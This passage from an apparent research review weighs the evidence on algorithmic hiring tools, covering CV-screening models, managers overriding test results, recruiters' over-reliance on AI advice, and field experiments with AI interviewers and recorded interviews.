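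The experiment also compared people hired by the algorithm with people hired by managers. Dargnies and colleagues describe the algorithm as only "marginally more efficient". Its hires were significantly more likely to earn a bonus when the comparison covered only people still employed when bonuses were decided.

Counting only the people who stayed could make a hiring method look better than it is. Suppose that managers and an algorithm each hire 100 people. Eighty of the managers' choices stay, and 32 of those 80 earn a bonus (40%). Only 60 of the algorithm's choices stay, and 30 of those 60 earn one (50%). The algorithm has the higher bonus rate even though it produces fewer good loan officers and more departures. There is no sign that this happened in the experiment, but an advantage among people who stayed is weaker evidence than an advantage among everyone hired.

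### Whether complex models beat weighted sums

A simple weighted sum may combine an employer's measurements of applicants as well as the advanced algorithms that vendors often advertise. Koenig and colleagues tested this in the fifth study of their article, on warehouse workers at an e-commerce company based in China. The company had data from 86,253 people who had done simulated warehouse tasks and answered questions about their work history when they applied. It then recorded their productivity and errors for three months, although more than half of the outcome data were missing.

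The researchers trained several models on the same data and tested them on workers whose data they had not used in training. Lasso is a weighted sum that drops inputs of little use, and XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The figures are correlations between predicted and actual results.

| Model | Productivity | Quality of work |
|---|---|---|
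| Ordinary weighted sum | .17 | .10 |
| Lasso | .17 | .11 |
| Random forest | .14 | .10 |
| XGBoost | .13 | .05 |
| XGBoost after tuning | .18 | .10 |

The first four rows mostly use the software's default settings, which put the complex models at a disadvantage. After the researchers tuned XGBoost, it predicted productivity only .01 better than the weighted sum did. None of the models could predict who would leave within a month, with AUCs of .50 or .51.

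Choosing the weights well made more difference than using a complex model. Scores from the company's earlier system, which used weights chosen by judgment, correlated .08 with productivity and .03 with quality. When the researchers fitted a Lasso model to each outcome and weighted the three predictions equally, the correlations rose to .15 and .10. These higher figures may be slightly too high because they were calculated partly on the workers used to fit the models, but the results for held-out workers are similar.

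The company did not use that version because it cared most about turnover, so it gave the turnover prediction 70% of the weight. This improved the correlation with turnover from −.02 to −.08, but the correlation with productivity was .09, barely above the old system's. Much of the possible gain in productivity was lost.

Even so, the researchers estimated that the new system could save more than $2 million a year. They assumed that replacing a worker costs $4,129, so the saving equals about 500 fewer departures a year in a workforce of roughly 200,000. A very weak prediction can be useful at that scale, though the saving is projected, not measured.

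Koenig and colleagues suggest that complex models added little because the data were already well organised. Such models may help more with language. In the study of managers' emails, a model that took account of the context of each word had validities of .27 for coaching and .24 for influence, compared with .25 and .22 for a model based on which words appeared. The gain is small, and both were machine-learning models, so the comparison does not show how well a simple sum would have predicted performance.

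HireVue's software uses both approaches. A neural network turns the applicant's words into 768 numbers, and the software adds thousands of indicators for individual words. It combines these using ridge regression, a weighted sum that keeps the weights small to avoid fitting quirks in the data. Liff and colleagues found that ridge regression did at least as well as two other kinds of weighted sum.

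### Missing evidence

Independent tests of commercial products are rare. HireVue's own staff produced most of the evidence on HireVue, and researchers without vendor ties mostly tested models they had built themselves. An outside team could check the .24 figure fairly easily if a vendor provided its scores and a client provided its performance records.

There is even less evidence on LLMs that score answers from a prompt. *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches* (Couvillion, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, compared them with models trained on data from 636 online workers. On a separate sample of 103 employees taking part-time MBA classes in China, the LLM scores did better, including in how much they added to the prediction of outcomes. But these people were not applying for jobs, and in a sample of 103, a measured validity of .20 could easily reflect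 a true value anywhere from almost zero to nearly .40.

Current LLMs are much more capable than the language models in most of these studies, so their scores may well predict performance better. Close agreement with human raters is not enough to show this, however. No meta-analysis of the validity of LLM scores seems to exist yet, and there are too few studies for one to be very informative.

Most follow-ups are also short. Supervisors rated the maintenance workers after 90 days, and the warehouse company measured three months of work. The loan officers' first-year bonus covers a longer period, but still only a small part of a career. A score might identify people who learn a job quickly without identifying those who are best at it after three years.

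Researchers have not shown that personality scores inferred by software add anything to an ordinary questionnaire in predicting job performance. They could, because scores from video are often almost unrelated to people's own answers. If each had a validity of .20 and they were completely unrelated, using both would give a validity of about .28. But if the software's score has no validity, adding it to the questionnaire would make the employer's predictions worse. To find out which is true, an employer could give applicants both assessments, hire without looking at the software's scores, and compare both with performance a year or more later.

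## Whether hires improve when algorithms screen applications

A valid score improves hiring only if it changes whom the employer chooses. Suppose a firm hires 100 people, and its recruiters would have chosen 70 of them without software. The software affects only the other 30 jobs. If 60% of the people hired for those jobs do well, compared with 50% of the people the recruiters would have hired instead, the firm has three more good workers.

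Economists have tested whether algorithmic screening improves hires by comparing the people firms hire with and without a score. Validity studies can't measure this improvement, because they measure only how closely scores match performance.

### A job test at 15 firms

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied what happened when 15 firms introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered questions about their technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and likely behaviour in various work situations. The vendor's algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how people who gave similar answers had performed on the job. The firms encouraged their hiring managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

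The vendor supplied the data, which cover nearly 266,000 hires. Turnover was a serious problem for these firms, because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training.

The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so the researchers could compare locations that already had it with those that did not. They adjusted for differences between locations, hiring dates and local unemployment. People hired with the test stayed about 26% longer, and their chance of staying at least a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. An earlier study of a job test in retail, by David Autor and David Scarborough, found a gain of about 12% in length of stay, counting only people who had already left. The gain at the 15 firms was about 14% when measured the same way.

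These firms had chosen to buy the test, so others might benefit less. The researchers also had data on output per hour, such as the number of calls handled, for about a quarter of the hires. The effect of testing on this output was small and not statistically significant.

### Managers who overruled the test

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for each green applicant left without a job when a manager hired a yellow one, and for each green or yellow applicant left without a job when a manager hired a red one. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made, because a manager with few green applicants has to hire other colours. If a manager has two jobs to fill, three green applicants and two yellow ones, hiring one of each colour makes two exceptions, because two greens are passed over for one yellow. Hiring both yellows would have made six,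 so the manager's exception rate is 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions by overruling the test hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% shorter tenure. Introducing the test lengthened tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above that.

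Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many of the exceptions managers made to test results came from bias or mistakes. A manager might have a good reason to overrule a test, such as noticing in an interview that an applicant rated red has an enthusiasm the questionnaire missed. But managers who made more exceptions did not end up with better hires, as they should have if they made exceptions only when they knew something useful.

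Another possible explanation is that the green applicants were unusually weak in the months when managers passed them over. To test this, the researchers compared applicants that managers passed over at first but hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens stayed only about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate is imprecise. The comparison leaves out applicants that managers never hired, and they may have been weaker.

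The data don't record job offers, so some apparent exceptions could be cases where the green applicants turned the job down. But the result held when the researchers looked only at applicant groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of green applicants. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers, but those who made more exceptions did not hire people with noticeably higher output per hour.

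This is strong evidence that overrides made retention worse on average, even though the study was not a randomised experiment. Some individual managers may still have chosen better than the test would have. The work was simple, and the managers did not generally supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues say managers' impressions may be more valuable in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

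### A randomised test of CV screening

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested a model that screened CVs for software engineering jobs at a large company. The company trained the model on four years of past applications, using applicants' education, previous employers, skills and the words in their CVs. The training label was whether the company had offered the applicant a job, so anyone recruiters had not interviewed counted as a failure.

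Over about a year, the model scored around 40,000 new applications and picked out some 800 people it estimated had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of them got an interview automatically, and the company's recruiters decided as usual whether to interview the rest. The interviewers did not know about the experiment, so they could not favour either group.

Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the model's choices anyway, and another fifth withdrew. The recruiters would have rejected the remaining 30%. Cowgill worked out these candidates' results from the difference between the two random groups. For example, if one group had 27 passes from 80 interviews and the other had 16 from 50, the 30 extra interviews led to 11 passes, or 37%.

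Applicants whom only the model would have chosen were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the model and the recruiters chose. They accepted 87% of the offers they received, a rate 15% to 18% higher than the comparison group's. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted per day.

Lines of code are a crude measure, because a good programmer may solve a problem in fewer lines. But the company did not reward staff for writing more lines, and colleagues reviewed every contribution, so people had little reason to pad their code.

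In the experiment, the company interviewed applicants whom recruiters would have rejected, but still interviewed everyone the recruiters chose. The most direct finding is therefore that adding the model's choices to the recruiters' was worthwhile. This suited the company, which wanted as many qualified engineers as it could find, but an employer with only ten vacancies would also need to know which of the recruiters' choices to drop.

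These results come from an unfinished draft with some figures missing. Six years later, Cowgill (2026) does not list the paper among selected publications or papers under review. Its randomised design is the best of any study here, but the exact numbers should be treated with some caution.

### How a biased record can train a useful model

The extra candidates the model chose often lacked the usual advantages, such as a degree from an elite college, a referral from an employee or previous experience. This is surprising because the recruiters whose decisions shaped the training data had tended to reject such people.

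Cowgill's explanation is that the recruiters were inconsistent. For example, a recruiter might repeatedly have to choose between a graduate of a famous university, with a 20% chance of passing the interview, and a graduate of an obscure one, with a 40% chance. If the recruiter prefers the famous university but picks the other graduate in 40 cases out of 100, perhaps because of a change of mood, the records will show about 16 offers to graduates of obscure universities (40 × 40%) and 12 to graduates of famous ones (60 × 20%). A model trained on offers will learn to rank graduates of obscure universities higher.

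If the recruiter picked those graduates only 10 times in 100, the records would show 4 offers against 18, and the model would copy the recruiter's prejudice. So whether a model corrects or repeats a bias can depend on how consistently people applied it.

This kind of learning may not last. Once an employer replaces its recruiters with a consistent model, it stops interviewing unfamiliar applicants by accident.

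### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance on purpose

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) designed a CV-screening model to find such applicants. They used 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their CVs.

An ordinary model gives interviews to the people with the highest predicted chance of success. That makes the best use of what the firm already knows, but teaches it little about people unlike those it has interviewed before. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

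score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty.

It works as follows.

1. The researchers train a model on applicants whom the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The model predicts each new applicant's chance of getting and accepting an offer if interviewed.
2. They calculate how much the applicant's characteristics differ from those of people in the training data. The more unusual the applicant is, the larger the bonus.
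3. They select the applicants with the highest totals for interview.
4. After every 100 applicants, they add the new interview results to the training data and fit the model again. The bonus shrinks for similar people, and the prediction for them becomes more accurate.

For an applicant whose only rare characteristic is a theatre degree, the bonus is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of theatre graduates in the training data. With 100 of them, the bonus is about 20 percentage points, so a theatre graduate with a predicted chance of 8% gets a total of 28%. She ranks above someone from a common background who has a predicted chance of 20% and almost no bonus.

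If the firm keeps interviewing theatre graduates and they keep doing badly, the prediction stays at 8% while the bonus falls. Once the data include 400 theatre graduates, the bonus is about 10 points and the total is 18%, so the next one ranks below the familiar applicant. If they do well, the prediction rises and they no longer need the bonus to get an interview.

### What the exploring model would have changed

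Li and colleagues compared the two models with the company's recruiters from January 2018 to April 2019. They retrained both models on new results but gave the ordinary one no bonus.

| Who chooses | Interviewees hired | Interviewees who are Black or Hispanic | Interviewees who are women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Ordinary model | 32% (estimate) | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% (estimate) | 24.3% | 38% |

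About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. Both models seem to find far more people whom the company would hire, but the ordinary model cuts the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubles it. Exploring appears to lower the hiring yield slightly, although the two models' estimated yields were about the same by the end of the period.

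When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, 14% of interviewees were Black or Hispanic, still a higher share than the recruiters', and the estimated yield fell only slightly. They also tried an ordinary model with a quota that matched the make-up of the applicant pool. Its estimated yield was only about 10%, possibly because it had to select about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every 100 applications, regardless of how strong that group was.

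No company has used these models to hire anyone. Li and colleagues know whom each model would have selected, but they had to estimate how the applicants recruiters rejected would have done in interviews. They did this by giving more weight to the results of similar applicants who got interviews. They could add new results to the training data only for people the company had interviewed, so neither model learned as fast as it might have in practice. They used simulated data to study how the models might behave over longer periods.

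The estimates would be too high if recruiters could spot weak applicants by something missing from the data. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others, so the researchers could test for this. If recruiters had useful extra information, the few people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than the larger number chosen by lenient ones, but they did no better. Recruiters also saw little more than the standardised information the researchers had.

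A more serious limitation is that the hiring yield does not measure job performance. At a yield of 10%, the company needs ten interviews to make one hire, and at 27% it needs about four. The higher yield saves senior employees a lot of time, but every hire still has to satisfy the same interviewers, so new employees may be no better than before.

Only a few hundred employees had performance records. Among them, the kinds of applicants recruiters preferred were less likely to receive a top rating. The models' scores were weakly, and mostly positively, associated with ratings and promotions. This gives some reassurance that the models would not harm performance, but the sample is too small and selective to show that they would improve it.

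### Recruiters who trust the software too much

Managers who overrule a good test waste some of its value, but recruiters may also make the opposite mistake and follow software without thinking. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better software makes this more likely. Checking a CV properly takes effort, which people make only when they are unsure of the answer. Accurate software leaves them unsure less often, so they may stop checking and miss its remaining mistakes.

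Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs for a software engineering job. The CVs were based on people who had taken an international test of adult skills. The recruiters had to judge them only on mathematical ability, so "accuracy" meant matching the test's maths scores, not choosing people who later did good work. Recruiters got either no AI advice or advice that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew which kind they were getting.

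Recruiters with the 85% tool spent less time on each CV than those with the 75% tool and were less accurate. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same experiment. The table uses his reading of the results.

| Advice | Accuracy of the tool alone | Accuracy of recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
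| Less accurate tool | 75% | 75.4% |
| More accurate tool | 85% | 74.4% |

The two groups of recruiters differed by only one percentage point, but those using the better tool scored more than ten points below the tool itself. If they had stopped paying attention and accepted all of its advice, they would have scored 85%. They scored near 74%, so they must have rejected a good deal of correct advice. Overruling the tool on a random 15% of CVs would have lowered their score by about that much.

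Collins also doubts that the difference between the two groups would appear in a new experiment. It was only just statistically significant on a measure that took account of recruiters' confidence. The recruiters had also read slightly different descriptions of the tools, with one said to perform "very well" and the other "well", so it is unclear what they were reacting to. He is more confident in the finding that recruiters with the better tool put in less time and effort.

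### Following biased advice

Paying less attention matters more when the software is biased. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI models, some of which preferred applicants of a particular race. The 90% figure in the headline of a trade-press article, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026), is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen the same applicants unaided. But it suggests that employers shouldn't count on human reviewers to remove a model's bias.

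Software can also counteract reviewers' own bias. In a field experiment by Avery and co-authors, reviewers rated women lower than men, and this gap closed when the reviewers saw the applicants' AI scores. Reviewers who follow a score can therefore make hiring more or less fair, depending on the score.

### When human review helps

For a yes-or-no decision, overruling the software improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. If the software is right 85% of the time, a reviewer who overrules it at random will be wrong in 85% of those cases. The reviewer therefore has to be good at recognising the software's mistakes, a skill that general hiring experience may not provide.

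The recruiters with the 75% tool had some ability to spot its mistakes. They were about as accurate as the tool, so roughly half of their overrides must have been right, compared with 25% if they had overridden it at random. But they would have done just as well by accepting every recommendation.

Cowgill's experiment supports the same conclusion. When recruiters did not know the model's recommendations, they approved about 60% of its choices, excluding applicants who had withdrawn. That share rose to 85% when they knew the recommendations. Deferring to the model was sensible in this case, because the recruiters' own ratings gave some indication of who would pass the interviews but added no information beyond the model's score.

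The studies of overrides and over-reliance are compatible. People can overrule good advice too often and also accept bad advice too easily, because they cannot tell good advice from bad.

Human review is most likely to help when the reviewer has relevant evidence that the software did not use. A recruiter who rereads the same CV can add little beyond catching obvious errors, such as a misread job title. Someone who phones a former manager or watches the applicant do part of the job may learn something new. Software can also give recruiters new evidence, as Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* when they showed recruiters reports of AI interviews. However, the outcome they measured was whether applicants passed a later interview, and two of them work with the vendor.

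Employers could test whether their own reviewers improve hiring by asking recruiters to record a judgment before seeing the software's score, then comparing how hires performed when the two disagreed. They would need to hire a few applicants whom only the recruiter liked and a few whom only the software liked. If overrides lead to worse hires, Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting their number, telling managers how their hires perform, or linking managers' pay more closely to those results. They warn that strict limits could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of the good ones.

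Applicants may want a person to make the decision whether or not that improves accuracy. But an employer that pays for human review to hire better people should check that the review leads to better hires.

### Trials of newer tools

Most of this evidence is about older models. The closest studies of algorithmic screening that Aka and colleagues cite, by Autor and Scarborough, Hoffman and colleagues, and Cowgill, all predate screening by LLMs. An LLM that was not trained on a firm's past hires might avoid repeating the firm's old hiring habits, but it would also lack information about who succeeded there.

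At least one randomised trial of newer screening is under way. Ali (2026, *AI Integration in Hiring*) plans to randomly assign 1,304 applicants to four equal groups. In two groups, an AI tool assesses the CVs before recruiters make the final decision, and in the other two, people do all the screening. One group in each pair also receives training in AI skills before recruitment. The trial began in July 2026 and runs until December 2027, so it has no results yet. It is unclear from the public registration whether the tool is an LLM.

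The researchers plan to collect performance reviews at 3, 6 and 12 months, along with retention and productivity data, as secondary outcomes, but only for applicants who get jobs. The main outcomes are test, CV and interview results, and the trial can reliably detect differences in these of 0.40 standard deviations or more. That is larger than the 0.35 standard deviations of job performance that an employer hiring one applicant in ten would gain by raising validity from .20 to .40. A tool could therefore be well worth using and still show no clear benefit in a trial of this size.

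## Whether hires improve when AI conducts or scores interviews

Three recent field experiments tested software that conducts or scores interviews, using people applying for real jobs. One replaced recruiters with an AI interviewer on the phone. Another showed recruiters reports of AI interviews before they chose a shortlist. The third tested recorded interviews, then had software and professional recruiters score the same answers.

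### An AI interviewer for call-centre jobs

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) studied about 70,000 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits for large American and European companies. They randomly assigned each applicant an AI interviewer, a human recruiter, or a choice between the two.

A full interview lasted 10 to 20 minutes. The software and the recruiters followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, and both could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a half-hour test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer. The software told applicants that it collected information but made no hiring decisions.

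Jabarian and Henkel (2025) give the detailed counts in an earlier version of the paper. The percentages below are shares of everyone assigned to each group, including people who never finished the interview.

| | AI interviewer | Human recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40,103 | 13,557 |
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed a month after starting | 5.42% | 4.62% |

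The AI interviewer led to 12% more offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after a month. Chance is very unlikely to explain these gains, but their exact size is uncertain. For example, the true increase in the share of applicants still employed after a month is probably between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points.

PSG's recruiters had expected worse results. In a survey after the experiment, 48% predicted that AI interviews would lower retention and 13% that they would raise it.

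### More hires of about the same quality

A rise in offers doesn't show that PSG chose better people. The firm had a steady supply of vacancies, so recruiters could make an offer to anyone they considered good enough. AI interviews might have increased offers just by making weak applicants look acceptable.

If that had happened, the people hired after AI interviews should have left sooner, but about 82% of those who started work were still employed a month later, whether an AI or a person had interviewed them. The 2026 version of the paper adds that the hires interviewed by AI were no less productive.

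So PSG got more workers of about the same quality. For every 10,000 applicants, AI interviews produced about 99 more people who started work and 80 more who were still there after a month, but the average new worker was no more likely to stay.

The paper found that, among everyone who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. The difference arises because more of them started work (73% against 69%). Many people who accept these jobs fail later checks or never turn up. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's university, Chicago Booth, wrongly reports the 6% as the difference among people who accepted an offer and started the job.

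Finding more suitable applicants helps a firm that can employ them all. With only 100 vacancies, a firm would have to use the larger supply to raise its standards, and the experiment did not test whether that produces better workers. One month is also a short test in an industry where, by some US estimates, up to 60% of workers leave each year.

PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian became PSG's unpaid chief AI economist after the study ended. A Google Cloud research programme helped fund the study.

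### Why recruiters made more offers

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI interviewer drew out more useful information. Its interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 in recruiters' interviews. Applicants interviewed by AI also tended to show conversational patterns that were associated with job offers in the human interviews, such as more exchanges with the interviewer.

The topic counts are weak evidence because recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early when an applicant failed to meet a requirement, while the AI interviewer did so in about 7% of cases. If an applicant lives too far away to commute, stopping after three topics saves everyone time and loses nothing. The longer AI interviews may have helped some people whom a recruiter would have dismissed too soon, but we can't tell that from the number of topics.

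Applicants also asked the AI interviewer fewer questions. Jabarian and Henkel consider this an advantage because applicants who asked recruiters more questions got fewer offers. But applicants are also deciding whether they want the job, and someone who asks nothing may not learn until later that it involves, for example, night shifts.

Part of the gain could also come from a difference in who made the decision. Recruiters judged the interviews they had conducted, while AI interviews went to a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant. Someone who reads a transcript may judge it differently from someone who has just had the conversation. To separate this from the effect of the AI, PSG would have needed another group in which one recruiter did the interview and a different one made the decision.

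AI interviews also took place much sooner, because applicants could do them right after receiving the invitation. People looking for call-centre work in the Philippines often apply to several recruitment firms at once, so PSG may have gained some workers simply by interviewing them first.

Recruiters scored AI interviews slightly higher than their own (2.01 against 1.90 out of 3) but relied on those scores less. Among people who applied in person, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points if the recruiter had done the interview, and by 7 points if the AI had. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the language test, so some of the benefit may have come from greater reliance on a standard test.

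The software had technical problems in 7% of AI interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters also took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones, which offsets some of the time saved.

### Applicants who chose the AI

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI, probably in large part for convenience. In a survey, applicants were about equally willing to recommend the firm after either kind of interview, though they found the AI less natural. About 3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by recruiters. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and the 6% represents about 20 people.

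Applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse on the tests, scoring 3.14 out of 6 for language, against 3.37 for those who chose a recruiter. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up study in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the same experiment to model what happens if employers take this choice into account when judging applicants. In their model, employers and strong applicants gain, while weaker applicants do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. If employers ignore the choice, applicants gain and employers lose.

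An employer that used the choice this way would also misjudge some applicants. A strong applicant might pick the AI only because she works during the day and it can call her at 10 p.m.

### Showing recruiters an AI interview report

Aka and colleagues ran two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interviewer questions applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and gives them a short coding task. It then rates each skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". Two of the four authors work for micro1.

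The first experiment tested the value of the information in the reports. It covered 1,108 people who had applied for four kinds of engineering job and completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly split them into two groups. Recruiters for one group saw CVs and an automated CV score, while recruiters for the other group also saw the AI reports. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which group each applicant came from.

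Of the finalists chosen with the help of the reports, 46% passed this last interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without them. The finalists chosen with the reports had lower CV scores on average but better skill ratings. About 48% of them had at least a mid-level rating in every skill, compared with 23% of the other finalists.

The difference in pass rates is 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5. Chance usually moves an estimate less than about two standard errors from the true value, so the true difference is probably between 1 and 34 points. The reports could make almost no difference or more than double the pass rate. There were only 140 finalists, so if the two groups were equal in size, about a dozen more people passed in one group than in the other.

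The number of recruiters may be an even bigger problem. The most applicants any recruiter reviewed was 266, which is also the size of the entire group without reports for one of the four jobs, so a single recruiter seems to have drawn up that group's shortlist. If only a few recruiters took part, those who saw the reports may simply have been better recruiters, and the standard error probably doesn't fully account for this.

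In the second experiment, micro1 advertised a junior software job, and 34,493 people applied. It invited a randomly selected 25,536 of them to an AI interview and handled the rest as usual. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. Nineteen finalists from the AI interview group passed, compared with 12 from the other group.

The difference is 20 points with a standard error of 11.8, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 43. On its own, this result is compatible with no benefit, but the similar result in the first experiment is somewhat reassuring. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 18 points with a standard error of 7, although the experiments did not test quite the same thing.

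Aka and colleagues also report larger estimates, of 29 and 26 points, after adjusting for finalists' CV scores and other characteristics. But the finalists' CV scores depended on whom the recruiters selected, so the unadjusted figures are a fairer test of which shortlist was better.

As with the models that Li and colleagues tested, the clearest benefit is fewer interviews per hire. At the pass rates in the first experiment, hiring ten people would take about 35 final interviews without the reports and 22 with them. Aka and colleagues have no data on how well the new employees did their jobs.

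### Where the reports help most

In the second experiment, about 21% of the people who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill on their CV that the software rated "Not Familiar". An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with the software in 96% of cases about whether the applicant had shown a skill. This suggests the software judged the transcripts well, but the applicants weren't necessarily lying, because a nervous person may know more than the transcript shows.

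Aka and colleagues also analysed past applicants who had done both an AI interview and a final human one. They trained models on half of these applicants to predict who would pass the final interview, then tested the models on the other half.

| Jobs | People tested | AUC without AI ratings | AUC with AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 497 | .62 | .79 |
| Other | 1,686 | .78 | .86 |

Given one junior applicant who passed and one who failed, the model ranked the one who passed higher 79% of the time with the AI ratings, up from 62% without them. The gain was smaller for other jobs, perhaps because experienced applicants' CVs already contain more evidence. The difference between the two gains is uncertain because only about 50 junior applicants passed.

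Everyone in this analysis had already impressed a recruiter, so the results may not apply to applicants in general. Some hiring managers may also have heard about the AI ratings. If so, the ratings would predict the managers' decisions partly by influencing them.

### The people who never finished

In the second experiment, three-quarters of the applicants micro1 invited to an AI interview did not complete it. In practice, recruiters ignored those applicants.

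Aka and colleagues found that women and more experienced applicants were slightly more likely to drop out, but all the recorded characteristics together explained less than 1% of the variation in who did. Once the researchers allowed for those characteristics, an applicant's predicted chance of doing well in the interview made no clear difference to whether they dropped out.

Five months later, the researchers looked up a subset of applicants on LinkedIn. About 21% of those who had completed the AI interview but failed it listed a new job, compared with 16% of those who had not completed it. Neither group had passed the AI interview, so the difference suggests that people who completed it were searching harder for work. Employers may find that motivation useful, but people who already have a good job have less reason to spend 40 minutes on an AI interview.

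The interviews also moved work from the employer to applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that recruiters saved about 78 hours, while applicants spent about 4,170 hours on AI interviews, or 53 hours for each hour saved. Only 35 applicants reached the final interview.

### How recorded interviews shrink the applicant pool

The micro1 experiment can't show how many people would have dropped out of an ordinary interview. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,296 US applicants for programming, web design or content creation jobs. The Australian Research Council funded the study.

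The researchers assigned each applicant at random to one of three next steps. One group only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested. Another had to book a live interview on Zoom. The rest had to record audio or video answers to five questions, and learned in advance whether software or people would score them.

| Next step | Applicants | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link | 667 | 85% |
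| Live interview | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview | 2,535 | 40% |

Clicking a link takes no effort, so the live interview is the fairer comparison. The 28-point gap is far larger than chance would explain, even with only 94 people in the live group. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points. Telling applicants that software would score them lowered it by about 3 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Most people who gave up were therefore probably put off by the recorded format, regardless of who would score it.

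Strong applicants dropped out too. Among those in the top quarter on CV score, 89% continued when they only had to click a link, 70% when they had a live interview and 40% when they had a recorded one. Applicants in general dropped out at about the same rates, so recorded interviews did not drive away the strongest applicants in particular.

Men and women were about equally likely to click the link, but men were 5 percentage points more likely to complete a recorded interview. The evidence that the recorded format caused this gap is borderline. The researchers found no similar pattern by race.

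To find out why people gave up, Avery and colleagues showed job advertisements and hypothetical invitations to 606 people with suitable skills. Those invited to a recorded interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live interview, and they considered the process less fair. People who thought more applicants had been invited, or that the process was less fair, said they were less likely to take part. It seems reasonable to put less effort into an interview that requires nothing from the employer and that hundreds of others are probably doing. Employers might therefore keep more applicants by inviting fewer people and telling them how few were invited.

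### Software and recruiters scoring the same answers

Avery and colleagues then had both software and professional recruiters score 1,019 completed interviews. The software was a widely used commercial product that uses only the transcript. Its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews rated by people. Four recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and used the same scoring criteria.

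The recruiters agreed fairly well with one another (a correlation of .66), but their scores correlated only .43 with the software's, so the two methods gave high scores to noticeably different people. The table shows who would make each shortlist. "Underrepresented" in the table mostly means Black and Hispanic applicants.

| Group | Men | Underrepresented racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who was scored | 59% | 32% |
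| Recruiters' top 25% | 63% | 30% |
| Software's top 25% | 48% | 37% |
| Recruiters' top 10% | 63% | 30% |
| Software's top 10% | 42% | 42% |

The recruiters' two shortlists were identical because so many applicants had the same high score. The demographic make-up of their shortlists was close to that of the applicant pool, while the software selected more women and more people from underrepresented groups. These differences alone don't show which method was fairer or more accurate, because nobody observed how well the applicants would have done the job.

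A year after the applications, the researchers found about 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn. An increase of one standard deviation in the software's score was associated with a 7.2-percentage-point higher chance of having a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. Only the software's score predicted which unemployed applicants had found work.

Both scores correlate only weakly with getting a new job, at about .14 for the software and .08 for the recruiters. Most applicants had only one human rater, whose random errors lower the recruiters' correlation. Averaging a large panel of recruiters would raise it to only about .10, so noise explains just part of the gap. In a model that included both scores, the software's advantage was 5.8 points with a standard error of 3.3, so it could be due to chance.

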